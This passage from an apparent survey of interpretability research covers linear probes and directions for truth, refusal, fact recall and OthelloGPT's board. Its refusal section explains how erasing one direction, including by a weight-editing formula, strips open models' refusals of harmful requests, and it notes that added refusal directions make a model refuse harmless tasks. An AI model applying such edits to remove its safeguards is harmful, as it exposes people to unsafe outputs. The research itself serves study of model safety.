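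Marks and Tegmark saw something similar in the 13B model. At layer 12, the axis that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly orthogonal to the axis for their negations, but the two aligned in later layers. True and false statements in the "larger than" and "smaller than" sets separated in opposite directions in the 13B model, but in the same direction in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models and later layers represent more abstract properties.

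The transfer results support this. In the two larger models, probes fitted on the pooled number comparisons labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with all three fitting methods. Knowing that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the two sets must share something in the activations. Probability alone doesn't explain the transfer, because when Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token, those probes did worse than chance on some of the sets where truth and probability diverge.

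For the interventions, they first used activation patching with two prompts that differed only in whether they said Chicago or Toronto was in Canada. One group of activations that affected the answer was at the statement's last word and full stop, much as models store a clause's sentiment at its comma. They then shifted these activations along each direction and asked the model to label Spanish translations as true or false. In the table, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

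| Direction fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
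| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference of means had a much larger effect than logistic regression, although both probes classified the translations about equally well. This fits Yao and colleagues' distinction between vectors one adds and probe weights.

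In the last row, though, a direction fitted on text with no facts in it changed the 13B model's answers by more than half as much as a complete reversal would. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because truth and probability are so strongly correlated in the translations. If so, the interventions alone cannot show that the direction represents truth, and the claim depends more on the transfer results. An intervention on the negated translations would have been a better test.

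They also note that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", and that they studied only LLaMA-2 models. A later paper, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), examines why a truth direction would form at all. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so telling them apart helped to predict the next token. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. The paper also reports a matching pattern in pretrained language models, so the explanation may apply to them too, but it does not test whether one truth direction works across many kinds of statement.

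### Refusal

A model's reply shows whether an intervention on refusal worked. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and at every token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They tested each of these candidate directions on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that best prevented refusal when erased and caused refusal when added, while otherwise changing the model little. They chose the direction for its effect on behaviour and did not claim that it was the best one for reading information from the activations.

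Without an intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Erasing the refusal direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

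The erasure can also be permanent. If no component can write along the direction, no activation will contain it. Arditi and colleagues therefore applied the erasure formula to every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, with $\hat r$ as the refusal direction scaled to length 1:

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W .$$

They tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table shows the share of requests each model complied with.

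| Model | Original | Edited, with default system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Removing one direction out of thousands removes most of the Qwen models' protection against harmful requests. The Llama-2 results are more mixed. With its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines, the 70B model still refused almost every harmful request after the edit, so something other than this direction can apparently keep it from complying. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt did not fully explain the difference between the two families.

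Researchers have since used the same method on newer models, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). They have also found that refusal is more varied than the 2024 title suggests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, those for tasks the model cannot do and those for requests that are too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to each other than to the rest. Steering along any of the 11 directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, though some of the differences between the directions affect how the model words its refusal.

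*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further challenges from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones that each contain infinitely many directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful. In the original experiment, the harmful and harmless instructions differed both in harmfulness and in whether the model refused them, so the difference between their mean activations could mix the two. The interventions are still good evidence that one direction can control refusal, but they don't show that refusal is one feature.

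### Facts and how often they appear in training

A fact such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" relates two things, so a linear claim about it takes a different form. Let $s$ be the activation at the subject, "Miles Davis", in a middle layer, and let $o$ be the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The claim is that one matrix and one constant vector approximate everything the model does in between, for every musician:

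$$o \approx W s + b .$$

Researchers estimate $W$ by measuring how $o$ responds to tiny changes in $s$ and averaging over eight examples. They then test the map by changing the activation for Miles Davis to see whether the model names another musician's instrument, such as the guitar, as his. In earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, a map of this kind worked in more than 80% of cases for a country's largest city, but in fewer than 30% for a star's constellation.

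Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the reason in the training data. They counted how often about 10,000 subjects and objects occurred together in the roughly two trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models, and compared the counts with how often the interventions succeeded for each relation. The correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared on its own and 0.59 for the object.

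Interventions succeeded more than 90% of the time once the average pair in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Each model's threshold was the same early and late in training, so relations that had reached it already had good linear maps in early checkpoints. Some relations below the threshold also had good linear maps.

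The results for constellations are evidence that the missing maps don't just reflect missing knowledge, although a model does know frequent facts best. With five examples in its prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the interventions succeeded only 44% of the time. The average star and constellation had appeared together only about 21 times. Only one other relation of the 24, between products and companies, showed such a large gap, so the evidence for nonlinear recall is limited. Merullo and colleagues don't know how the model recalls the constellations, and they didn't retrain a model with altered frequencies to test whether frequency itself causes the linear map.

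The pattern holds across models. A predictor fitted on OLMo's linear maps estimated how often a word appeared in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's output probabilities.

### OthelloGPT

It is easier to say what a good internal representation would contain for a board game, which has a known state after every move, than for text, where researchers must guess which features a model might need. Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on chess transcripts and found that it predicted legal moves with high accuracy, which suggested that it was tracking the pieces. They did not examine its activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, extended the idea to the simpler game of Othello and did examine the model's activations.

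In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Black goes first. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

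Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained a transformer with 8 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream to predict the next move. The input is a list of squares, such as "C5, C4", with one token for each of the 60 squares outside the centre, and doesn't include the board, the rules or the colours. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues left every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data.

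They then fitted probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained network, but only to 25.4% on the random one. Since the more flexible probe barely reduced the error on the random network, it was probably not computing the board from the moves by itself.

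A linear probe can reach an accuracy of nearly 80% even if it is poor at telling black discs from white. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty, and the list of moves shows directly which ones. A probe that identified the empty squares perfectly and picked a colour at random for the rest would be right about $53 + 47/2$, or 76%, of the time.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by adjusting activations, in small steps and over several layers, until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc changed. They compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrong or missing move as an error. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 positions that can occur in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 that can't. The model evidently used the board, and Li and colleagues concluded that its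 representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023), Nanda noticed that some neurons in Li's model were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. This makes sense if the model represents a disc as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). That representation would suit a model that predicts moves for both sides, because swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's.

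A short game shows why this makes a linear probe for colour fail. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens with C5, which leaves E5 black. If White replies with C4, E5 stays black. If White instead replies with E6, E5 turns white, and it stays white after Black plays F4. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc on E5 is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is.

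| Moves so far | To move | E5 | Label | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | White | Black | Yours | $-\alpha - \beta + c$ |
| C5, C4 | Black | Black | Mine | $\alpha + \beta + c$ |
| C5, E6 | Black | White | Yours | $-\alpha + \beta + c$ |
| C5, E6, F4 | White | White | Mine | $\alpha - \beta + c$ |

After the first two moves, the disc can be black and mine or white and yours. One move earlier, it was black and yours. Suppose the activation stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions. A linear probe can then only compute $\alpha m + \beta t + c$, for constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$. To recognise black, it must give positive scores in the first two rows and negative scores in the last two. But each pair of scores adds up to $2c$, which would have to be both positive and negative, so no linear probe classifies all four rows correctly.

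The relation is an exclusive-or, because a disc is black when either the disc is mine or White is to move, but not both. A nonlinear probe needs just two hidden units to compute it, since the sum $\max(0, m+t) + \max(0, -m-t)$ is 2 in the black rows and 0 in the white ones. Nanda speculated that Li's nonlinear probe had learned something like this.

Two other results support the explanation. Nanda's linear probes for black and white were almost perfect when he fitted them on odd moves only or on even moves only, as they should be if the turn no longer varies. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, retrained the model on 5 million games and found that a linear probe identified whose turn it was more than 99% of the time. Counting moves would not always give the answer, because players sometimes have to pass.

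*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then fitted linear probes on all moves, using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and tested them on 1,000 held-out games. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) trained a separate OthelloGPT and got nearly the same results. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across layers.

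| Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 76.9–79.6% | 62.2–75.0% | 74.9–75.8% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 88.7–98.3% | 63.4–98.7% | Not tested |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 90.9–99.6% | 90.8–99.5% |

The 62.2% probably comes from the token embedding, before any layer has run, since Hazineh and colleagues got 75.7% after the first layer. So the fair comparison is between about 75% for colour and about 99% for the relative labels. With the relative labels, the simpler linear probe is also more accurate than the nonlinear probe for colour.

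As a control, Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to a randomly initialised network and reported accuracies of 33.9% to 37%. These figures are strangely low, because always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time, and Li's linear probes reached 71% to 73% on a random network. The control probes seem to have failed to learn even how common empty squares are, so they are a poor measure of how much the moves alone reveal about the board. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game is a better baseline from the same experiments, and it is right 61.8% of the time.

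The new description has three states for each square, as the old one did, so it gains no flexibility from extra features. This matters because changing the labels after a linear probe has failed could protect the hypothesis from any evidence. Nanda also reports that Chris Olah had predicted in advance that Li's probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected a truly nonlinear one. Still, Nanda and colleagues accept that what counts as linear can depend on the choice of feature. If a neuron stored the square of the distance between two objects, one person could call it a nonlinear representation of distance and another a linear representation of distance squared.

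### Editing the board

Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at several layers. On Li's test of 1,000 positions, this reduced the average number of errors from 2.723 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 for Li's more complicated method. The test compares equal numbers of predicted and legal moves, so each wrong prediction also leaves out a legal move and counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 therefore means about one wrong move in every 20 positions. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

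Baldwin got good results from adding directions at just one layer, but found that editing one square could change others. In one example, changing the disc on A1 also changed the one on B2 in the model's internal board, because the probe's directions for the two squares were not orthogonal. The probe might have learned a correlation between neighbouring squares, or the model might store them together.

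Baldwin then replaced the whole activation. The probe turns 512 numbers into 192 scores, three for each square, and a matrix called its pseudo-inverse can turn 192 chosen scores back into 512 numbers. Baldwin used this matrix to build an activation from the board of a different game, then overwrote the model's own activation, which discarded anything the probe did not capture. Across about 28,000 such edits, the model did best when the replacement came after layer 4 or 5. In one example, it still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board, despite some noise. Attention could still bring in information from the real game, which may account for the noise.

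Probes read the board best in later layers than the ones where edits work best. Baldwin's probes were most accurate at layer 6, and Hazineh and colleagues found that edits had no effect on the predicted moves in the last two of eight layers, where their probes were at or near their best. They suggest that the model finishes building the board by the middle layers and has used it before the last layers run. Du, Hong and colleagues also retrained the model and again found that probe accuracy rises with depth (*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, 2025). *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) treats the linear board as an established result.

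Hazineh and colleagues also trained much smaller versions of the model. One with a single layer and a single attention head still made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of the full model. But replacing the board represented in the activations with another one did not change the one-layer models' moves in the expected way. The same edit did change the moves as expected in a model with four layers and one head.

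## What a successful linear probe does not settle

A successful linear probe, like the one for the one-layer OthelloGPT, shows only that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the label. The labels may be easy to separate whatever the activations contain, and the model may never use the information the probe finds. Even if the model does use it, the probe's accuracy is consistent with many arrangements of the activations and many ways of computing the next move.

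### What a linear classifier can separate by luck

With enough dimensions, a linear classifier can separate points under almost any labels. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave a formula for how many labellings it can handle. There are $2^p$ ways to give each of $p$ points one of two labels. In $N$ dimensions, a classifier without a constant can perfectly separate

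$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

of them. The formula is exact if every set of $N$ or fewer points is linearly independent, and an upper limit otherwise.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. A separable labelling of the old points stays separable for at least one label of the new point. It stays separable for both labels if some separating plane can pass through the new point, because shifting that plane slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the plane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so this happens for $C(p,N-1)$ labellings. Hence $C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$, and repeating this step gives the formula.

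A constant acts as a weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so it raises $N$ by one. For the four corners of a square, $N$ is 3 and the formula gives $2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings. The other two are the exclusive-or labellings, and the linear probes for black and white discs failed on one of them.

OthelloGPT's activations have 512 dimensions, so $N$ is 513 for a probe with a constant:

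| Number of activations | Share of random labellings a linear probe can separate perfectly |
|---|---|
| 513 or fewer | 100% |
| 950 | 99% |
| 1,026 | 50% |
| 1,100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | Less than 1 in $10^{2000}$ |

A perfect fit is no evidence with 500 activations, but with 10,000 it is almost certainly not luck. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted board probes on 50,000 games, or close to three million activations, so the number of dimensions can't explain why those probes work.

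Testing on held-out data gives further protection. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two planes that both fit the old points perfectly would label it differently. For random labels that happen to be separable in 512 dimensions, about 95% of new points are ambiguous by his formula after 1,024 examples, and 11% after 5,120. A probe fitted to random labels will do no better than chance on held-out examples. Real categories are easier to predict, as Cover noted, because their members tend to cluster.

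### Control tasks

Held-out data helps less if the same items appear in both the fitting and test sets. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem with probes that labelled words by part of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. For comparison, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and used it in every sentence, so "run" might always be labelled as a comma. Most words in the test text also occur in the fitting text, so a probe can do well on these random labels, even in new sentences, by recognising each word and remembering its label.

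Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the task with random labels. This supports the preference for linear probes, though even the linear probe memorized many random labels.

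Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Individual words may simply be easier to recognise from the first layer, and knowing the word is usually enough to predict its part of speech.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks, which test probes on random labels. The paper's prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on such labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks assume that activations can't contain information about random labels, so any success must come from the probe. But activations do contain that information if they identify the word and the word determines the label. The objection seems right. Control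 tasks are still useful, though, because they show how well a probe could do using word identity alone.

Researchers now design controls for the shortcuts in their own data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes scored higher than these controls by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

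A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the property it was trained to predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property. For example, a probe trained to predict truth might instead detect how probable a sentence is. If true sentences in the dataset tend to be more probable, the probe will still do much better on the real labels than on random ones, so its selectivity will be high. A control task only tests whether the probe can fit random labels, so it would not reveal this shortcut.

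### Information the model does not use

If an activation is $(m, s)$ and later computations use only $s$, a linear probe can recover $m$ perfectly even though changing $m$ has no effect on the model's output.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, uses the properties that a linear probe can detect in it. They fitted a probe for a property such as part of speech, erased the directions it used and fitted a new probe to what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could detect the property, then measured how much worse BERT had become at filling in words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much worse BERT performed once the property was removed.

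Erasing a probe's direction may not remove the feature, because the activation can also encode it along other directions. Suppose the activation is $(m, m)$, where $m$ is 1 or −1. A probe with weights $(1,0)$ recovers $m$ perfectly. Erasing that direction leaves $(0, m)$, from which a new probe with weights $(0,1)$ recovers $m$ just as well. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear probe can beat guessing from the label frequencies exactly when the mean activation is the same for every label. Here, the two means differ by $(2,2)$, so erasing the direction $(1,1)$ removes $m$ in one step.

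Later work has made erasure tests look less reliable. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed that a probe tends to rely partly on features that are merely correlated with its target. Erasing the probe's direction can therefore damage something else the model needs while leaving some of the target in place. Canby and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of intervening on a feature and found a trade-off between changing the target completely and leaving other features alone. Methods that erase a feature changed it much less completely than methods that switch it to another value. Performance can therefore drop after erasure because other features were damaged, or stay the same because the target feature was not fully removed.

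A distinction can also remain in a form that linear probes can't read. If activations for "mine" were spread evenly around a small circle and those for "yours" around a larger circle with the same centre, both means would be at the centre and no linear probe could separate the two groups. Measuring the distance from the centre would still separate them every time.

Singh and colleagues tested whether OthelloGPT stores a second copy of the board that linear probes could read. For each square, they fitted a probe to predict which of three states the square was in from the activations after layer 5. The probes were 99.4% accurate on 10,000 test games. A probe's prediction depends only on the differences between the three states' scores, so each probe uses two directions. They erased both directions from the activations and fitted the probe again on the same data. The refitted probes were 33%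 accurate, which they describe as no better than random, and they concluded that the representation of the board is unique.

If the 33% figure holds up, the result is striking, since the probes for BERT needed many rounds of erasure. But 33% would be chance level only if the three states were equally common. On average over a game, about half of the squares are empty, so a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about half the time. Either the accuracy gives equal weight to each state, or the second set of probes failed to learn how common each state is. In the latter case, they might also have missed a surviving copy of the board.

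The test used only linear probes at one layer, so it can't rule out a copy of the erased information that is nonlinear or elsewhere in the model. It also measured what a probe could read after the erasure, not which moves the model made. The evidence that OthelloGPT uses these directions still comes from the board edits by Nanda and colleagues.

### The same accuracy from different shapes

Even when a model uses what a probe reads, the probe's accuracy says little about how the activations are arranged. Suppose a model has one activation for each of $n$ items, $h_1, \dots, h_n$, all different and all of the same length $r$. Build a probe by using each activation as the weights for its own item, and let the highest score decide. When the input is $h_i$, the scores are

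$$h_i\cdot h_i = r^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_j\cdot h_i = r^2\cos\theta_{ij} < r^2 \quad (j\neq i),$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two activations. The inequality holds because two different vectors of the same length can't point the same way. The correct item therefore always wins. Nothing in the proof depends on how many items there are or what shape they form, so it covers a million points around a circle in two dimensions.

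The lengths need not be equal if the probe has constants. Subtracting half the squared length of $h_i$ from its score gives

$$h_i\cdot h - \tfrac12|h_i|^2 = \tfrac12|h|^2 - \tfrac12|h-h_i|^2,$$

which is highest for the item nearest to $h$. Real activations for one item form a cluster and not a single point. A probe built from the centres of the clusters is still always right if every activation is closer to its own centre than to any other.

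*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres et al., 2025) describes a real example of structure that a successful linear probe would miss. Bai and colleagues trained two small transformers, each with two layers and four attention heads per layer, to multiply four-digit numbers. The one trained only on questions and answers got about 1% of the products right. The other also saw the intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed during training, and it got every product right.

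When they plotted the successful model's final activations along the three axes of greatest variation, the ten digits formed a pentagonal prism. The even digits were at the corners of one pentagon, the odd digits were at the corners of a parallel one, and digits that differ by five faced each other. An ideal version puts the digit $n$ at

$$h_n = \big((-1)^n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{5}\big).$$

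All ten points have the same length, so the proof applies. For the digit 0, the probe gives 0 a score of 2, and the next highest scores are about 1.31, for 4 and 6.

Now suppose another model placed the digits in order around a circle, like the hours on a clock. A probe for the digit would again be perfect, but other probes would tell the two models apart:

| Question for a linear probe | Digits around a circle | Digits on the ideal prism |
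|---|---|---|
| Which digit is it? | Always right | Always right |
| Is it even? | Can't be right for all ten | Always right |
| Is it 5 or more? | Always right | Can't be right for all ten |

On the circle, the even digits and the odd digits both have their mean at the centre, so any weighted sum has the same average for both groups and can't be positive for one and negative for the other. On the prism, the line from 6 to 8 crosses the line from 0 to 2, so no plane can have 6 and 8 on one side and 0 and 2 on the other. To learn the arrangement, a researcher should therefore probe for groups of items as well as single items.

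The trained model fits the ideal only approximately. For each input, Bai and colleagues took the dot product of the final activation with each digit's embedding and fitted the ten resulting numbers with six functions: a constant, the parity term $(-1)^n$, and waves that go through one or two cycles over the ten digits. The fit explained a median of 99% of the variation. This is strong evidence, since six such functions would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers on average. The fit was weaker for the embeddings themselves, at 84%. Adding waves with three and four cycles necessarily made every fit perfect, because ten independent functions can fit any ten numbers.

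The prism is the clearest pattern in the activations, but it may not be the only one. The six functions also include the single-cycle wave, which is the circle from the table. If the model has a weaker version of that circle in other dimensions, a probe could still separate the high digits from the low ones.

Lee and colleagues use the prism to illustrate their objection to the "bag of linear directions". A direction towards the centre of each cluster is enough to read off the digit, but a list of ten such directions does not show the parity or the remainder after division by five. They suggest that linear directions in general may be projections of a richer structure.

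The prism is itself made of directions, one for parity and two for the pentagon, so a defender of linear representations can reply that the linear description was right and only the list of features was wrong. This is a good answer about the geometry, but perfect accuracy on ten digits still did not identify the right list. The shape alone also does not prove that the model computes with it. The model that failed at multiplication had no visible prism, which suggests that the successful model uses its prism, but Bai and colleagues report no intervention that moves an activation from one pentagon to the other.

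### From a readable board to the rules that use it

A probe that reads the board state doesn't show how the model computes that state or what the model does with it. In OthelloGPT, much of this computation seems to consist of many small rules, each about a few squares.

Lin and colleagues argued for this in a 2024 post, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics". Singh and colleagues describe one neuron from the post, in layer 1, that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's whenever B4 and C4 are occupied and the opponent has just played A4. This is often correct, because a move at the edge tends to capture the discs next to it. But the rule ignores whose discs they are. Suppose the discs from B4 to E4 all belong to the player and F4 is empty. If the opponent makes a move at A4 that is legal because it captures discs along another line, it captures none of these, but the rule still marks three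 of them as the opponent's. Other neurons could correct the mistake, and the probes' accuracy suggests that something usually does.

Singh and colleagues then searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts how active the neuron is from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs it turned over. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model's accuracy remained high when they replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, layer by layer, but dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead, especially in layers 5 and 6.

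They also tested individual rules. For each playable square, they chose two line patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. The table gives the average effect on the move's probability across the 48 squares outside the middle 4-by-4 block.

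| Effect on the move's probability | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for the pattern that their rules describe. Singh and colleagues summarise the difference as 5- to 10-fold, which fits the most severe drops, but the average drop was only twice as large. In most cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. They take this as a sign that the model has other ways of predicting legal moves. They found no short rule for the other half of the neurons in layer 5.

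Singh and colleagues conclude that the local rules operate on a linear representation of the board, alongside more distributed computation. Unlike some readers, they don't take a collection of such rules as evidence against a world model, meaning an internal representation of the board that the model updates and uses to choose its moves.

The rules of Othello give some support to the view that the model applies the rules rather than relying on heuristics. A move is legal if it captures discs along at least one line. There are 960 line patterns that allow a capture from one of the 60 playable squares, and a list of them all defines a legal move completely and correctly. We would therefore expect a model that applies the rules properly to have neurons that each detect a few of these patterns. The argument doesn't cover the neuron for A4, whose rule for updating the board is a real shortcut,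 and the half of the case for heuristics that rests on this neuron still stands.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests for world models through behaviour. If two histories lead to the same state, a model that tracks the state should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. For example, in Othello games that start with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, the opening C5, C6, D6 produces the same board as D6, C6, C5, with White to move. A model that predicts different legal moves after these two openings is not relying on the board alone.

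Their main example was a set of transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The models nearly always proposed a legal next turn, and probes could recover the current intersection from their activations. But the models had no coherent map of the city. They often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place, and the street maps implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist. In one test, closing 1% of the streets reduced the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to 67%.

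Defenders of the world-model reading can point to the Othello results in the same work. A model trained on random legal games, like the one Li and colleagues studied, did very well on these tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Random games include many moves that good players would never make, so they may force a model to learn the whole board. The linear results for OthelloGPT also come from random games, so they may be weak evidence about models whose training data covers the possible states less evenly, as ordinary text surely does.

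In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on small new tasks to see which distinctions the models used most readily. The Othello models tended to group games by their legal next moves, and could confuse different boards that allowed the same moves. This is compatible with a 99% accurate board probe, because activations can contain information about the board that the model tends not to use when learning a new task.

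## Why a sum of directions loses who is paired with what

An activation can contain every feature of a scene and still not record how they go together. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the usual linear picture of an activation as

$$x = \sum_{i} a_i v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength. This is the formal version of the "bag of directions". A sum comes out the same in any order, so the formula records which features are present and how strongly, but no relation between them.

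Their example is a duck perched on a capybara. With one direction for each animal, the activation is $v_{\text{duck}} + v_{\text{capybara}}$, and a capybara perched on a duck gives the same sum. Adding a direction for "perched on" doesn't help, because both scenes contain it. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish the scenes, because their activations are identical. In OthelloGPT, by contrast, a nonlinear probe could still recover the colours of black and white discs when linear probes failed.

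A network could mark the animal on top by giving that animal's direction a larger strength. But then a strong "duck" reading could mean either that the duck is on top or that the picture shows it very clearly.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The problem is much older than language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, raised a version of it against connectionism, the view that the mind works like a network of simple connected units. Applied to the two animals, their argument runs as follows:

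1. Thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thought brings with it the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that a duck is on a capybara can also think that a capybara is on a duck.
2. Mental representations with parts would explain this. A mind that builds the first thought out of "duck", "capybara" and "on" already has everything it needs for the second.
3. The nodes of a connectionist network have no such parts. The only basic relation between two nodes is that activity in one raises or lowers activity in the other.
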